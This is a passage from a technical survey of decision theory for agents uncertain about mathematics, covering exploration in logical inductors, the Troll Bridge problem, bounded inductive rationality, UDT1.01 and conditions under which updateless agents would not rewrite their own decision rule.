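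Trying policies instead of single actions also matters in games. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, an opponent that foresees a trial of cooperation can defect on that round, and the agent learns that cooperating is worth 0. Demski suggests trying a policy called NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than the agent estimates the opponent will. Against NicerBot, an opponent that cooperates with probability q gets about 1 + q on average, so it does best by cooperating almost always. The agent would see its trials of NicerBot go well and adopt the policy. But this works only if the opponent takes the agent's response into account. Demski grants that simpler opponents would defect anyway, and that a shrewder one might defect to push the agent towards a more generous policy.

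*An environment for studying counterfactuals* (2018) describes the main difficulty with what it calls early exploration, the use of an early stage for trials. By the time the agent acts, its later prices reflect whether there is a trial. If there isn't one, the actions it will not take again have probabilities near zero, and conditioning on them gives unreliable values. The agent could rely on its early beliefs, under which a trial is still possible, but it would then ignore everything it had learned since. Policy selection is a compromise in which the chosen program can use the later prices, but the agent's values for programs are never better than those of stage f(n).

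One commenter on that proposal called exploration a hack and thought an agent should rely instead on the uncertainty it naturally has before it finishes thinking. Another asked why nearly all the standard algorithms for repeated gambles then use exploration. The reply was that those algorithms accept a loss in early rounds to gain information for later ones, whereas in a one-off decision the trial only gives the untaken action a defined value. Demski's agent falls between these cases because it faces a long series of problems but cares only about the current one. By its own standards, trying a worse program is therefore simply a loss.

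### Making trials rarer

*Density zero exploration* describes an idea of Garrabrant's for reducing this loss. The rate of trials should fall towards zero, but slowly enough that the expected number of trials is infinite. A trader that misprices an option every day then keeps losing money until it has none left. A rate of 1/2ⁿ on day n falls too fast, because it gives only one expected trial over all time, which a rich trader can afford. A rate of 1/n gives about 14 expected trials in the first million days, and the total grows without limit.

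A trader can still defeat the 1/n schedule by mispricing the option only on days 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the rates on those days again add up to one expected trial. The agent therefore needs an unlimited number of expected trials within every infinite set of days that a trader could efficiently pick out. Garrabrant's method gives each such set X a positive weight p(X), with all the weights adding up to 1, and makes the rate on the kth day of X at least p(X)/k. The overall rate still falls to zero, but the protection can be very slow to arrive. If the powers of 2 have a weight of 1%, that set's contribution to the schedule adds up to one expected trial only after more than 10^43 of those days.

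*A difficulty with density zero exploration* raises a problem with proving that the trials keep occurring. The natural argument is that if they stopped, a trader could profit without limit by selling shares in "there is a trial today". But the trader may wait a long time to find out whether a trial took place. If it keeps selling in the meantime, its possible debts grow without limit. If it waits for each result, it trades on so few days that the shrinking prices may add up to only a limited profit. The author later decided this was not a serious problem, because if the delay has a known limit, there is a sparser series of days on which results arrive in time, and the schedule guarantees enough trials on that series too.

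Lowering the rate of trials reduces the expected loss from them but doesn't change their results. In Garrabrant's original problem, an unforeseen trial of taking 5 still earns 0.005, however rare it is. A falling rate also doesn't protect an agent from actions that do permanent damage, since the agent will eventually try each of them. *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downwards near the ground, and randomly overwriting one's own source code. A commenter suggested that an agent could learn mostly from trials by similar but simpler agents, which it can simulate. The author replied that an agent following the standard rule would still explore just as much.

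### The Troll Bridge problem

A trial is useful only if it shows how the environment would respond if the agent chose the same behaviour deliberately. Trials never show this in the Troll Bridge problem, which comes mainly from Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is, but a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses as a trial. In Demski's version, staying is worth 5, crossing deliberately is worth 10, and crossing as a trial is worth 0.

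The best policy is to cross deliberately, but an agent that starts out undervaluing this policy never discovers its mistake. It crosses only in trials, and each trial earns 0, which seems to confirm its low estimate. Making the trials foreseeable doesn't help, because the troll responds differently to trials than to deliberate crossings, however well it can foresee them.

This first failure depends on the agent's initial beliefs. As Demski notes in *Troll Bridge*, a fuller account of the problem, a simple learner that starts out optimistic will cross, collect its reward and keep crossing. The more surprising claim is that an agent that can reason about its own code will eventually stop crossing, whatever its initial beliefs.

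The argument relies on Löb's theorem, which also lay behind the proof that led an agent to take five dollars. Kurt Gödel constructed a sentence that in effect asserts "I am not provable", and showed that it is true but the system cannot prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts that in 1952 Leon Henkin asked about sentences that assert "I am provable". Three years later, Martin Löb showed that the system can prove them. Löb's theorem extends this result to any sentence S. The system can prove "if S is provable, then S" only when it can prove S.

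Let B be the sentence "if B is provable, then S". If the system could prove B, it could also prove that B is provable, and so it could prove S. So if B is provable, S is provable. Suppose the system has proved "if S is provable, then S". It follows that if B is provable, then S. This is B itself, so the system has proved B. B is therefore provable, and S follows.

For Troll Bridge, let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses on problem n, its utility is 0". Demski's proof sketch then goes as follows:

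1. Suppose that by stage f(n) the inductor's deductive process has proved C.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses on problem n. Either the program it judged best crosses, or this is a trial.
3. Since the process has proved C, the early market should value crossing at about 0 and staying at 5, as long as n is large enough for its prices to respect proofs of this kind. The program judged best therefore stays.
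4. So the agent must be crossing as a trial. The troll blows up the bridge and the utility is 0.
5. Now drop the supposition that the agent crosses. Steps 2 to 4 show that if it crosses, its utility is 0, which is C.
6. Drop the supposition that the process has proved C. What remains is that if the process proves C by stage f(n), then C is true, for sufficiently large n.
7. The deductive process can follow this reasoning itself. By Löb's theorem, it proves C.
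8. The early market then values crossing at about 0, and the agent crosses only in trials.

The market can tell whether n is large enough by checking how close its own prices are to respecting such proofs.

The agent concludes that crossing would be bad by reasoning about what could have led it to cross, although the rules of the problem don't make deliberate crossing dangerous. Acting on this conclusion makes it true, because the agent then crosses only in trials. It gets 5 on each problem where it could have had 10, and its experience fits its beliefs perfectly.

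Demski stresses that the agent is not weighing a risk. The argument needs only that crossing as a trial is worth less than staying, so the agent would still refuse to cross if an explosion left it with 4.99. The agent may also cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then stop when the deductive process reaches the proof.

A slower-growing f only postpones this. With logical coins, later problems can use harder digits, so an early stage that grows slowly may never catch up with them. But in Troll Bridge, one general argument covers every large n and does not become harder in the same way. Suppose the deductive process finds it by stage 1,000. An optimistic agent can then keep crossing until about problem 2^1000 if f(n) = log₂ n, or about problem 2^(2^1000) if f(n) = log₂ log₂ n. The agent could avoid the proof forever only if f stopped growing, and then its judgement of policies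 would stop improving too.

Abandoning random trials wouldn't obviously help. Agents that choose by proof use a similar device, the chicken rule, which makes an agent take any action it proves it won't take. If the agent's logic is consistent, the rule never takes effect, but it still blocks self-fulfilling proofs like the one in the five-and-ten problem. But if a troll blows up the bridge whenever this rule makes the agent cross, much the same argument as before applies. Demski calls this a catch-22 because the rule prevents one kind of bad proof and allows another.

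*Musings on Exploration* argues that Troll Bridge is an unfair test. One can design a similar troll for almost any method of learning by trial, because the troll punishes the experiments that reveal what causes what. This is a good defence of the agent that starts out pessimistic, which has no way to learn that deliberate crossing is safe, but a weaker defence of the agent in the proof, which may have crossed safely many times and could continue. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski uses this difference to identify a real Troll Bridge problem, in which the agent must refuse to cross whatever its starting beliefs, even though crossing would have gone well.

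A commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning sounded sane in plain words, because an agent that crossed would have to trust its own logic more than any consistent agent can. Demski was not convinced. He compared the agent to a chess player who rejects a move because only someone who had gone mad would make it. The move may look mad only because the player avoids it, so the player should first work out where it leads, without assuming madness.

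### Whether the market has to act on the proof

Demski offered the proof as a sketch and had not checked it in detail. Paul Christiano, commenting on the original post, did not believe the argument and urged care with Löb's theorem and the words "sufficiently large". He suggested considering a trader who has 90% of the initial money and really wants to cross. This case threatens step 3 because, if the trader can keep the value of crossing high despite the proof, the agent crosses deliberately and gets 10, so the trader keeps its money. There may then be no n large enough for the proof to determine the agent's choice.

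Demski replied that the answer might depend on the kind of inductor. In one kind, the price of a sentence jumps to 100% as soon as the deductive process proves it. A proof that crossing is bad would then ruin the rich trader immediately, so step 3 would hold. In other kinds, the price of a proved sentence approaches 100% rapidly but not at once. Demski could see how this delay might block the argument, but expected much the same result.

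Löb's theorem in its usual form allows proofs of any length, so it may not apply when computation is limited. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed. This version helps with step 7, but it does not settle whether a market with a rich dissenting trader will act on a proof.

*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018), by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, finds that the answer to Christiano's case depends on the market. If prices jump to 100% when a statement is proved, the agent probably ends up refusing to cross.

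The standard logical inductor also appears able to fail, because of a loophole in its limits on traders' budgets. The inductor scales down trades that could lose more than the trader's budget. But once the deductive process has proved a sentence, a trader who buys shares in it cannot lose money in any world still considered possible, so the limit has no effect. A small trader can therefore wait for the proof and then place the largest order it can specify, which overwhelms the rich trader and lets the proof determine the price, as step 3 requires.

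Diffractor notes that the same loophole invalidates an argument that different logical inductors can settle on taking different bills in the five-and-ten problem. If there were a proof that taking the 10 pays ten dollars, even a rich trader that bet against it would lose. This fits Eisenstat's earlier comment that proofs can handle the simplest version of the problem. But Diffractor strongly suspects that the order in which proofs appear could still lead an inductor to either bill.

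Diffractor then altered the market by capping the number of shares a trader can move at once. The altered market is not strictly a logical inductor, because a trader could exploit it with rapidly growing bets on settled sentences, but Diffractor found that the good properties proved for logical inductors still hold. In this market, a rich trader called the enforcer can apparently keep the agent crossing. On Demski's scale of payoffs, the enforcer starts buying contracts on crossing when their price falls below 5.1, and spends all its money if necessary to keep the value of crossing above 5.05. Its opponents must accept at most 5.1 for contracts that usually pay 10, so they tend to lose money. Since a proof of C would no longer stop the agent from crossing, step 3 fails, and so does the argument for C.

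This result also has gaps. Diffractor assumed that news of explosions does not systematically arrive before news of safe crossings, and was confident, but did not prove, that the enforcer's opponents would be very unlikely to overtake it through a run of luck. Diffractor called the solution "horribly hacky" and expected the right one to use no exploration steps.

Demski later called this general approach worryingly unprincipled. Making the market's beliefs follow proofs more strictly would improve those beliefs but worsen the agent's decisions, and no principle about belief explains why the market should be less strict in this one case. Demski's alternative is to keep a separate estimate of what would happen if the agent crossed. This estimate would normally match the conditional expectation, but could differ from it under the supposition in step 1. The agent could then still expect 10 from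 crossing, so it would cross, and the proof would fail. In practice, the two estimates would never differ. Demski had not yet worked out how to construct such an agent.

### Testing hypotheses that promise more

The theory of bounded inductive rationality makes testing part of the definition of a rational agent, instead of adding random trials to a decision rule. In each round t, the agent chooses an option, gives an estimate eₜ of its reward and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. Oesterheld and colleagues state two exact requirements for how these estimates relate to actual rewards and to the rewards that hypotheses promise:

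- **No overestimation.** The average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds must not stay above zero as T grows.
- **Coverage.** The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the promised reward exceeds its own estimate. It may do this infinitely often only if it keeps testing the hypothesis by taking the recommended option, and the total of actual minus promised rewards in those tests falls without limit.

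Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.4, and the other gives a binary digit of π as the reward, with a more distant digit each round. The agent cannot predict these digits, which average 0.5. One hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. When the agent tests it, the reward is on average about 0.01 more than promised, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it and must eventually give an estimate of at least 0.49. Hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on push the estimate to 0.5 in the same way. Because the agent must not overestimate, its actual rewards must also average 0.5, so it must take the digit in almost every round. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for the digit falls short by about 0.4 per test on average, so the agent may keep rejecting it but must still test it now and then.

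In the five-and-ten problem, the hypothesis "take 10 and get a reward of 1" is always correct. An agent that kept taking 5 would violate the coverage requirement, because it would have to reject this hypothesis in every round without a failed test to justify the rejection.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis bids its promised reward, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses also receive allowances, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. The total allowance per round falls to zero, but each hypothesis's own allowance adds up without limit, so even one with a terrible record can eventually afford another test. The allowances have much the same effect as a falling rate of trials, but require no randomness. The auction also leaves no role for Garrabrant's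 rich trader, because hypotheses can bid only for the right to choose an option and cannot bet that a different option is bad.

Many standard learning algorithms are instead designed to minimise regret, the difference between what the agent earned and what the best option would have paid. Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem where minimising regret leads the agent to earn less. If the agent takes the first option with probability p, that option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more. Always taking the first option earns 0.75, compared with 0.25 for always taking the second. But regret is p²/4, which is lowest when the agent always takes the second.

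The guarantee that their agents will do at least as well as a reliable option applies only when the agent faces an endless series of problems and can identify the option and compute its guaranteed reward efficiently. The option must also give at least that reward every time the agent takes it, including in tests. If the option's rewards are unpredictable, a similar theorem guarantees the agent at least their average, provided that the agent cannot compute in advance which rounds will give higher or lower rewards. Both results concern average reward in the long run, and the agent aims only for the current round's reward, ignoring effects on later rounds.

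Troll Bridge does not meet the condition on tests. If we divide its payoffs by 10, staying guarantees 0.5 but a trial of crossing yields 0, so the theorem guarantees an average of only 0.5. An auction has no separate trial step, so we would also have to specify which crossings the troll punishes. If it blew up the bridge whenever the winning hypothesis lacked a good record, "cross and get 1" would fail every test and the agent could reject it forever. But if crossing always yielded 1, the agent would have to learn to cross, whatever it could prove about its reasons, because the criterion lets it keep rejecting a hypothesis only if the hypothesis fails its tests.

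How each agent responds to the other's tests also determines whether two of these agents can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some pairs do cooperate, by constructing agents that coordinate their tests. When one tests defection, the other defects in the same round, so the test earns 1 (on the earlier scale), less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. Garrabrant's exploring agent, by contrast, learned to defect because its trial defections went unpunished. Other pairs that satisfy the criterion can settle on outcomes barely better than mutual defection.

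The options can themselves be policies, but the criterion does not determine what the agent knows when it chooses one. Suppose each round is a new counterfactual mugging, with payoffs rescaled to between 0 and 1. The agent learns to pay if it chooses its policy before the toss and the predictor responds to that round's choice, but it learns to refuse if it chooses only after seeing heads and the round's reward includes only what happens afterward.

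## Updateless choice when thinking itself changes beliefs

A policy for counterfactual mugging has to cover only two observations, heads and tails. But the beliefs of an agent with limited computing power can also change when it does more calculation, and a policy that assigns actions only to what the agent sees doesn't specify how to respond to such changes. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's entire belief state as its observation. For a logical inductor, this state is the full list of current prices, and a policy assigns an action to every list the inductor might reach.

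The market cannot assign probabilities to such lists in the usual way, because they are too long. At any stage, a logical inductor has priced only finitely many sentences, and a sentence stating all those prices is far longer than any of them. Suppose a market prices 1,000 sentences to the nearest cent. There are 101^1000 possible lists, and a sentence describing one of them must contain a thousand numbers. The market has no meaningful price for "tomorrow's list will be this one". An updateless agent needs such prices, because it weights a policy's results by the probability of each observation.

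Policy selection avoids this problem by comparing short programs that can read the later prices, but the agent must choose its program at a single early stage. Later work has tried to give an early market sensible beliefs about situations that might arise afterwards, either by simplifying the environment or by adding rules for pricing very long sentences.

### Environments that take fewer numbers to describe

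In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) set out to adapt UDT 1.0 to an agent with limited computing power. Diffractor planned ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but the sequence's index lists only the first five. These explain the main ideas and outline the algorithm in words.

For example, an agent might make three observations, each 0 or 1, and take one of two actions before each. A history is the string of observations so far. The agent acts at seven histories: one before the first observation, two after one observation and four after two. A policy picks an action at each history, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies. In a policy-dependent environment, the next observation may depend on the whole policy, so a complete description of the environment needs a probability for every combination of history and policy, which is 7 × 128 = 896 numbers.

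Diffractor calls an environment locally affine if each action contributes separately to these probabilities. Let x₁ to x₇ be the probabilities with which the policy takes the second action at each of the seven histories. The probability that the next observation after history h is 1 must then have the form

c(h) + m(h,1)·x₁ + m(h,2)·x₂ + … + m(h,7)·x₇,

where c(h) and all the m's are fixed numbers. Changing the action at one history then has the same effect whatever the agent does at the others. Each history needs only eight numbers, so the whole environment needs 56. The saving grows quickly with the number of steps:

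| Steps | Histories | Policies | Numbers for a full description | Numbers if locally affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 896 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10^307 | about 9 × 10^310 | 1,047,552 |

Counterfactual mugging meets this condition. The probability of the prize after tails equals the probability that the agent would pay after heads, so switching from refusing to paying raises the probability of the prize from 0 to 1. If the predictor expected payment from 80% of agents that would pay and 30% of those that would refuse, switching would raise that probability by 0.5.

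The two-button problem does not meet the condition. If the agent presses green with probability p the first time and q the second, it wins $10 with probability pq, so the effect of changing either probability depends on the other.

An agent can still approximate such an environment by picking a default policy and measuring the effects of small departures from it, as one approximates a curve by its tangent. But the approximation can be badly wrong for policies far from the default. If the default is to press green with a probability of 10% each time, the tangent estimate of the chance of winning the $10 by always pressing green is 19%, while the true chance is 100%.

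### Influence measures

The size of each m in the formula is the influence of one action on what follows a given history. An influence of 0.03 means that switching the action changes the probability of the next observation by three percentage points. The influences of all the agent's actions on one observation together make up its influence measure.

If the formula gives valid probabilities for every policy, the influences on any one observation add up to at most 1. This is because switching every action in the policy that makes the observation least likely raises the observation's probability by the sum of the influences, and no probability can rise by more than 1.

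This limit rules out a trap in which the environment punishes the agent at the start if its policy departs from a prescribed one anywhere, even in situations the agent never reaches. An updateless agent that gave this environment enough weight would follow the prescribed policy forever, because however much it learned, it would still count its policy's effect on the start. With seven histories, each single departure would raise the probability of punishment by 1, for a total influence of 7, so the environment breaks the limit.

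However, the hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior can pass the same test. Its zero rewards begin only after the agent has actually deviated. If a recognisable observation marks the start of hell, only the action just before that observation affects its probability, so the total influence is 1. An agent that considered only environments of this restricted kind could therefore still follow an arbitrary policy because it expected zero rewards if it stopped.

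Influence measures also indicate when early beliefs will control a later decision. Diffractor compares the probability of reaching a situation with how much the action taken there influences the start. If a situation has a probability of one in a million but an influence of one in a thousand, the effect on the start will probably decide what the agent does. Since the influences add up to at most 1, and each such situation is less probable than it is influential, the agent should meet at most one of them on average. A full calculation would also include influences on later observations. In a history that the agent considered very unlikely, it could defer to its early beliefs indefinitely.

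Even in a locally affine environment, choosing one action at a time may not give the best policy. In Diffractor's Surprise Game, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster, which earns 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with probability p, which is also the probability that the agent fights. The expected utility is

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p),

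which is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. Whether fighting is a good idea depends on how often the agent fights.

In Diffractor's solution, the agent estimates p and checks whether fighting slightly more often would help. If p is below 1/4, it would, so the agent fights. Otherwise it takes the safe reward. If a logical inductor supplies the estimate, its price should settle near 1/4, because if the price stayed lower, the agent would fight every time and traders could profit by betting on it to fight. The agent ends up fighting about a quarter of the time without using random numbers.

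This method finds a policy that no small change improves, but that policy may not be the best one. In the two-button problem, if the other press is green with probability q, switching this press from red to green is worth 15q − 5 dollars. An agent that starts with q below one third presses red and learns to expect red. Diffractor expects getting stuck like this to matter less when there are very many policy-points, because gradual improvement generally works well in large search spaces, but this is not a proof.

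### Planned and unplanned observations

A table of responses can cover heads and tails, but the agent has to do calculations to fill it in. It needs to know the expected utility of paying and how paying influences the other branch, and it needs a guess at what it will do elsewhere. The results of these calculations also affect its choice, so they are observations too. Diffractor calls an observation plannable if the agent could decide on a response in advance, and unplanned if it reacts without having done so. Adding the results of calculations to the table would create new entries, and filling those in would take further calculations, whose results would again be unplanned.

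UDT1.01 lets the agent use unplanned observations as they arrive, but specifies which beliefs to use for each effect of an action. For effects on its future, the agent uses its current beliefs. For effects on its past, which arise when something has predicted the action, it uses the beliefs it held at the time of the affected event. For effects on a branch that did not occur, it uses the last beliefs it held before it knew which branch it was in. In counterfactual mugging, the agent would use its current beliefs to judge the cost of paying, and its beliefs from just before the toss to judge what paying would bring in the tails branch. The agent therefore doesn't have to use one early stage f for all its decisions.

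The agent adds these effects together, so a large enough benefit now can outweigh an earlier commitment. It also corrects for cases where its earlier self expected it to misjudge an action, for instance because an opponent responds to early commitments but is too simple to foresee later decisions.

An earlier self only needs to estimate how much each later action changes its own expected utility, not how the action affects every other situation. In the ten-step example, this reduces the million or so numbers to about a thousand for each earlier self. But the agent still needs a source for these numbers, and most of them concern policy-points it will never reach.

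### Beliefs that the market works out on request

With 100 steps instead of ten, there would be more than 10^30 histories, and no early market could list its beliefs about all of them. The fifth post of *UDT1.01* proposes that the market instead be able to work out a belief when a later self asks for it. The later self would typically ask how much a certain action in a certain situation would change expected utility at the earlier time. The early market would hold an implicit belief about the answer, much as someone who can multiply has an implicit belief about the product of two numbers they have never multiplied.

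Answering takes time, and extra thinking time could let the early self discover facts it was supposed to be ignorant of. Diffractor therefore limits the extra time to an amount proportional to the length of the question. The position of the trillionth digit of π takes only 13 digits to write, so the early self would not have time to compute the digit, and the agent would pay if it lost a logical coin toss based on it. If the coin were instead the parity of 206,892,346, the early self would see at once that the number is even, and the agent would refuse to pay.

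An ordinary logical inductor cannot answer isolated questions like this. Traders may base their bets on the price of any sentence they can name, so the market must compute all its prices together. It must also check that no trader has overspent, which would mean adding up bets on infinitely many possible questions.

Diffractor's solution uses the image of a Hilbert Hotel, which has infinitely many floors, with sentences of length n on floor n. Each day, traders take money from a bank on the ground floor and place bets as they go up. On each floor, a trader can see only prices from that floor or below, up to that day, and can spend only money it is carrying or left there earlier. It then leaves some of the remaining money there and carries the rest upstairs. When the deductive process proves a sentence, the bank pays the winning traders on the ground floor the next day. Pricing a sentence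 of length 50 on a given day requires computing prices only for the first 50 floors up to that day, which is a finite calculation.

This gives the early market a price for any policy-point a later self might ask about, but the price may not be a good one. *UDT1.01* describes three unsolved problems:

- Prices of short sentences can no longer respond to prices of long ones. If the market predicts low utility overall but, when asked about particular situations, predicts high utility in most of them, traders cannot use the second set of prices to correct the first. Some of Diffractor's arguments for the algorithm relied on bets of this kind.
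- Traders can cheaply push estimates of influence to extremes. When an action is very unlikely, a tiny change in price can greatly change what the market expects from it. Such estimates can lock in terrible decisions, while the traders responsible risk almost nothing. An auction, like the one used for bounded inductive rationality, would force them to put down real money for each claim of influence, but Diffractor had not worked out how to build one in.
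- Prices on very high floors are unreliable. A trader that always carries its money further up may never get it back. One that leaves enough behind on the way to avoid this has almost nothing left beyond some floor, where a more patient trader can set the prices. Traders can correct prices a very long way up, but they then wait so long for their winnings that they can do so only on rare days.

Diffractor was fairly sure that on day n the market could give sensible prices to sentences of length up to any fixed multiple of n. Beyond some such range, one has to expect the early market's beliefs to be worthless. The agent is safe if the early market's beliefs also include that distant actions hardly influence it, because a later self can then ignore that market and consult a more recent one. But this is itself a belief about distant actions, and traders can distort such beliefs at little cost,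 which is the second problem on the list.

### Treating a change of prices as an observation

Sam Eisenstat addressed the size problem in unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe. Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction uses the fact that the logical induction criterion places no practical limits on the prices of very long sentences. A sentence counts as small on a given day if the market prices it through trading that day, and large otherwise. Large sentences can have any price without making the market exploitable, so one can choose prices that turn every later change of belief into an ordinary Bayesian update.

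Suppose the market prices a small sentence S at 50 cents today and, to keep the number of possibilities finite, that tomorrow's price must be 20, 50 or 80 cents. Eisenstat's construction also prices large sentences of the form "tomorrow's price of S will be 80 cents". It requires today's probability of S given that sentence to be 80%, and likewise for the other possible prices. It also requires the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by their probabilities, to equal today's price. Probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% satisfy this, since a quarter of 20 plus half of 50 plus a quarter of 80 is 50. If tomorrow's price turns out to be 80 cents, the change from 50 cents is the result of conditioning on that fact.

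In the full construction, the large sentences describe prices for all the small sentences at once:

Pₙ₋₁(φ) = Σ Pₙ₋₁(the list on day n is Q) · Q[φ],

where φ is a sentence, the sum runs over all possible lists Q, and Q[φ] is the price that list Q gives to φ. The rounding must become more precise quickly enough that it does not let traders exploit the market. The deductive process must also eventually confirm what each day's list was.

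This supplies some of what Garrabrant said was missing. The prices on any day now act as a prior over the price lists of later days, so an updateless agent can treat those lists as observations. For example, it could use the market's prices on day 20 to choose a policy that covers every list the market might reach by day 1,000. But the day 20 prices may still be very poor estimates.

The two requirements also allow a useless solution, in which the market assigns 100% probability to tomorrow's prices being the same as today's. In the example, weights of 0%, 100% and 0% also give an average price of 50 cents. The agent would then give no weight to what happens at any other list of prices. Demski and colleagues point out that the market's prices for small sentences would probably contradict this solution, because a logical inductor learns that its prices change. They conclude that the construction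 needs further rules to connect its large beliefs with its small ones.

### Beliefs about responses the agent has never made

Even with good probabilities for future price lists, the agent would still need to know what follows from each possible response to them. UDT 1.0 requires the expected utility given that "my policy takes action a when the price list is Q". This is also a large sentence, and Bayesian logical induction does not specify what to expect if it is true.

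Martín Soto, Demski and Alex Appel worked on such rules in *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, which Soto's CV lists as a technical report for the 2023 symposium of PIBBSS, a research fellowship programme. According to Demski and colleagues, the report added enough rationality conditions to specify a version of UDT, though not a very good one, and did not lead to a theorem about whether an agent would want to keep using it. Soto (2024) drew on this work in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* to argue that there is probably no fully satisfactory way to implement updateless choice.

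Soto also proposed a rule called universal instantiation, which requires the market to give each particular case of a general claim at least the probability it gives the general claim, even if the sentence describing that case is long. Suppose the market gives 99% to the claim "whatever my prices are, if I would pay after heads, the predictor rewards me after tails". Then it must give at least 99% to the same claim about any particular price list. If it also gives a 10% chance that the agent would pay when it has that list, then the chance that the predictor fails to reward the agent, given that it would pay, is at most 1% divided by 10%, or 10%. The market therefore gives at least a 90% chance of reward, given that the agent would pay, even though it has never observed this policy-point and could not have priced it by trading.

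This is how people generalise about walking in front of buses, but universal instantiation can spread errors just as easily. If an agent never takes the ten dollars, the statement "whatever my prices are, if I take the ten dollars, I get nothing" is true in formal logic, for the same reason that spurious counterfactuals are true. A market that learned from this agent's behaviour could therefore become confident in the statement. If the market assigned it a probability of 99.9%, and assigned a 2% probability to the agent taking the ten at a particular price list, it would have to assign at least a 95% probability to the agent getting nothing, conditional on taking the ten at that price list. The market therefore still needs evidence or exploration to learn good generalisations.

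The other proposed rule, real-value coherence, requires expectations to add up. In counterfactual mugging, if the agent expects a policy of paying to contribute −$5 through heads and $50 through tails, it must expect $45 from the policy as a whole. Logical inductors eventually respect such sums for the sentences they price through trading, but they need not do so for large sentences. With this rule, an agent can work out the value of an unfamiliar policy from the values of its parts. But if it wrongly expects $0 through tails, it will satisfy the rule by valuing the policy at −$5.

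Demski and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that some version of these rules would let UDT 1.0 work for an agent that is uncertain about mathematics.

An older proposal works in the opposite direction. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treated untaken actions and updatelessness as separate obstacles, and *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* asks whether solving the problem of untaken actions would also solve updatelessness. The proposal assumes that the agent has a trustworthy formal theory of the utility it would have had under another strategy, and uses that theory as a partial substitute for an early standpoint. Solving the untaken-action problem then means finding such a theory.

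### Counterfactual mugging with evidence

A poor prior does less harm if the agent acts as though it had updated whenever that is the better policy. The variant of counterfactual mugging with practice tosses shows when it should. In the first version, the predictor holds the practice tosses fixed. If the estimated probability of heads is h, a policy of paying after those tosses is worth

−10h + 100(1 − h) = 100 − 110h

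dollars, which is positive if h is below 10/11. Since every bias was equally likely beforehand, k heads in N practice tosses give an estimate of (k + 1)/(N + 2). Nine heads in ten give 10/12, so paying is worth about $8.33 on average. Ten heads in ten give 11/12, so paying loses about 83 cents and the agent should refuse. Nine heads in nine give exactly 10/11, and the agent is indifferent.

In the second version, the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen. Let r be the prior probability of seeing a particular run of practice tosses. Paying after that run costs at most 10r dollars on average, but it raises the chance of the prize by r whenever the final toss is tails. That happens half the time, so the average gain is 50r dollars. The agent should therefore pay even after seeing ten heads in ten practice tosses.

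In both versions the agent follows the best policy under its prior, and it uses the practice tosses only if the predictor does. Demski and colleagues generalise this by dividing the expected utility of a choice into branches, one for each observation:

E(u | φ) = Σ P(o | φ) · E(u | φ, o),

where φ says what the agent does at one observation, and the sum runs over all the observations o. If φ has almost no effect on the probabilities of the branches or on the utility of the other branches, only the agent's own branch matters to the choice. The agent then acts as if it had updated. In Diffractor's terms, the action has almost no influence elsewhere.

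Demski and colleagues want the same to hold for calculations, so that an agent with terrible early beliefs about mathematics would usually act on its later, better ones. They have not yet found a way to guarantee this, partly because it is unclear what should count as an observation.

It would also depend on the agent's beliefs about influence. Suppose the agent is in the first version but wrongly believes it is in the second. After ten heads in ten, it pays, expecting this to help in cases where it would have seen other practice tosses. These payments lose money on average, but the agent expected that, so the losses don't show that it is wrong. To discover the mistake, it would have to refuse after ten heads and find that its chance of the prize after other runs was unchanged, but it never refuses.

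### Whether the agent would change its own decision rule

Garrabrant objected that an agent which chooses one action at a time may want to replace its own decision theory. Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which an updateless agent would not want to. They say a property "tiles" if an agent with that property has no motive to change it. They present their theorems as preliminary sketches.

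The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes that a policy's utility depends only on its outward behaviour, so two policies that act identically have equal utility, even if one of them rewrites the agent. For every policy that involves self-modification, another behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent chooses everything in one enormous calculation. A realistic agent has to trust later decisions that it cannot yet predict. UDT 1.0 is closer to a realistic agent because it chooses each action separately. Their first theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes that if another policy is at least as good overall, each of its actions looks at least as good by itself. They criticise this assumption as bold because it means the agent already thinks its own decisions are good.

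Their main theorem says that UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action, under five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the action at exactly one other observation, and cannot make the agent modify itself again there (Limited Self-Modification).
- A self-modification is worth the same as an action that looks identical from outside but changes nothing, given that the agent would take the forced action anyway (Fine-Grained Fairness).
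- For any two observations, consider the best pair of actions the agent can find by comparing specific actions. The agent must expect to do at least as well if it knows only that its action at the second observation will be the one from the best pair (Faith in Joint Argmax).
- The agent is certain that the action its formula picks at the second observation is the one from the best pair (Action Coordination).
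- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0 at every observation, though it need not know which actions this will lead to (Knowledge of Decision Procedure).

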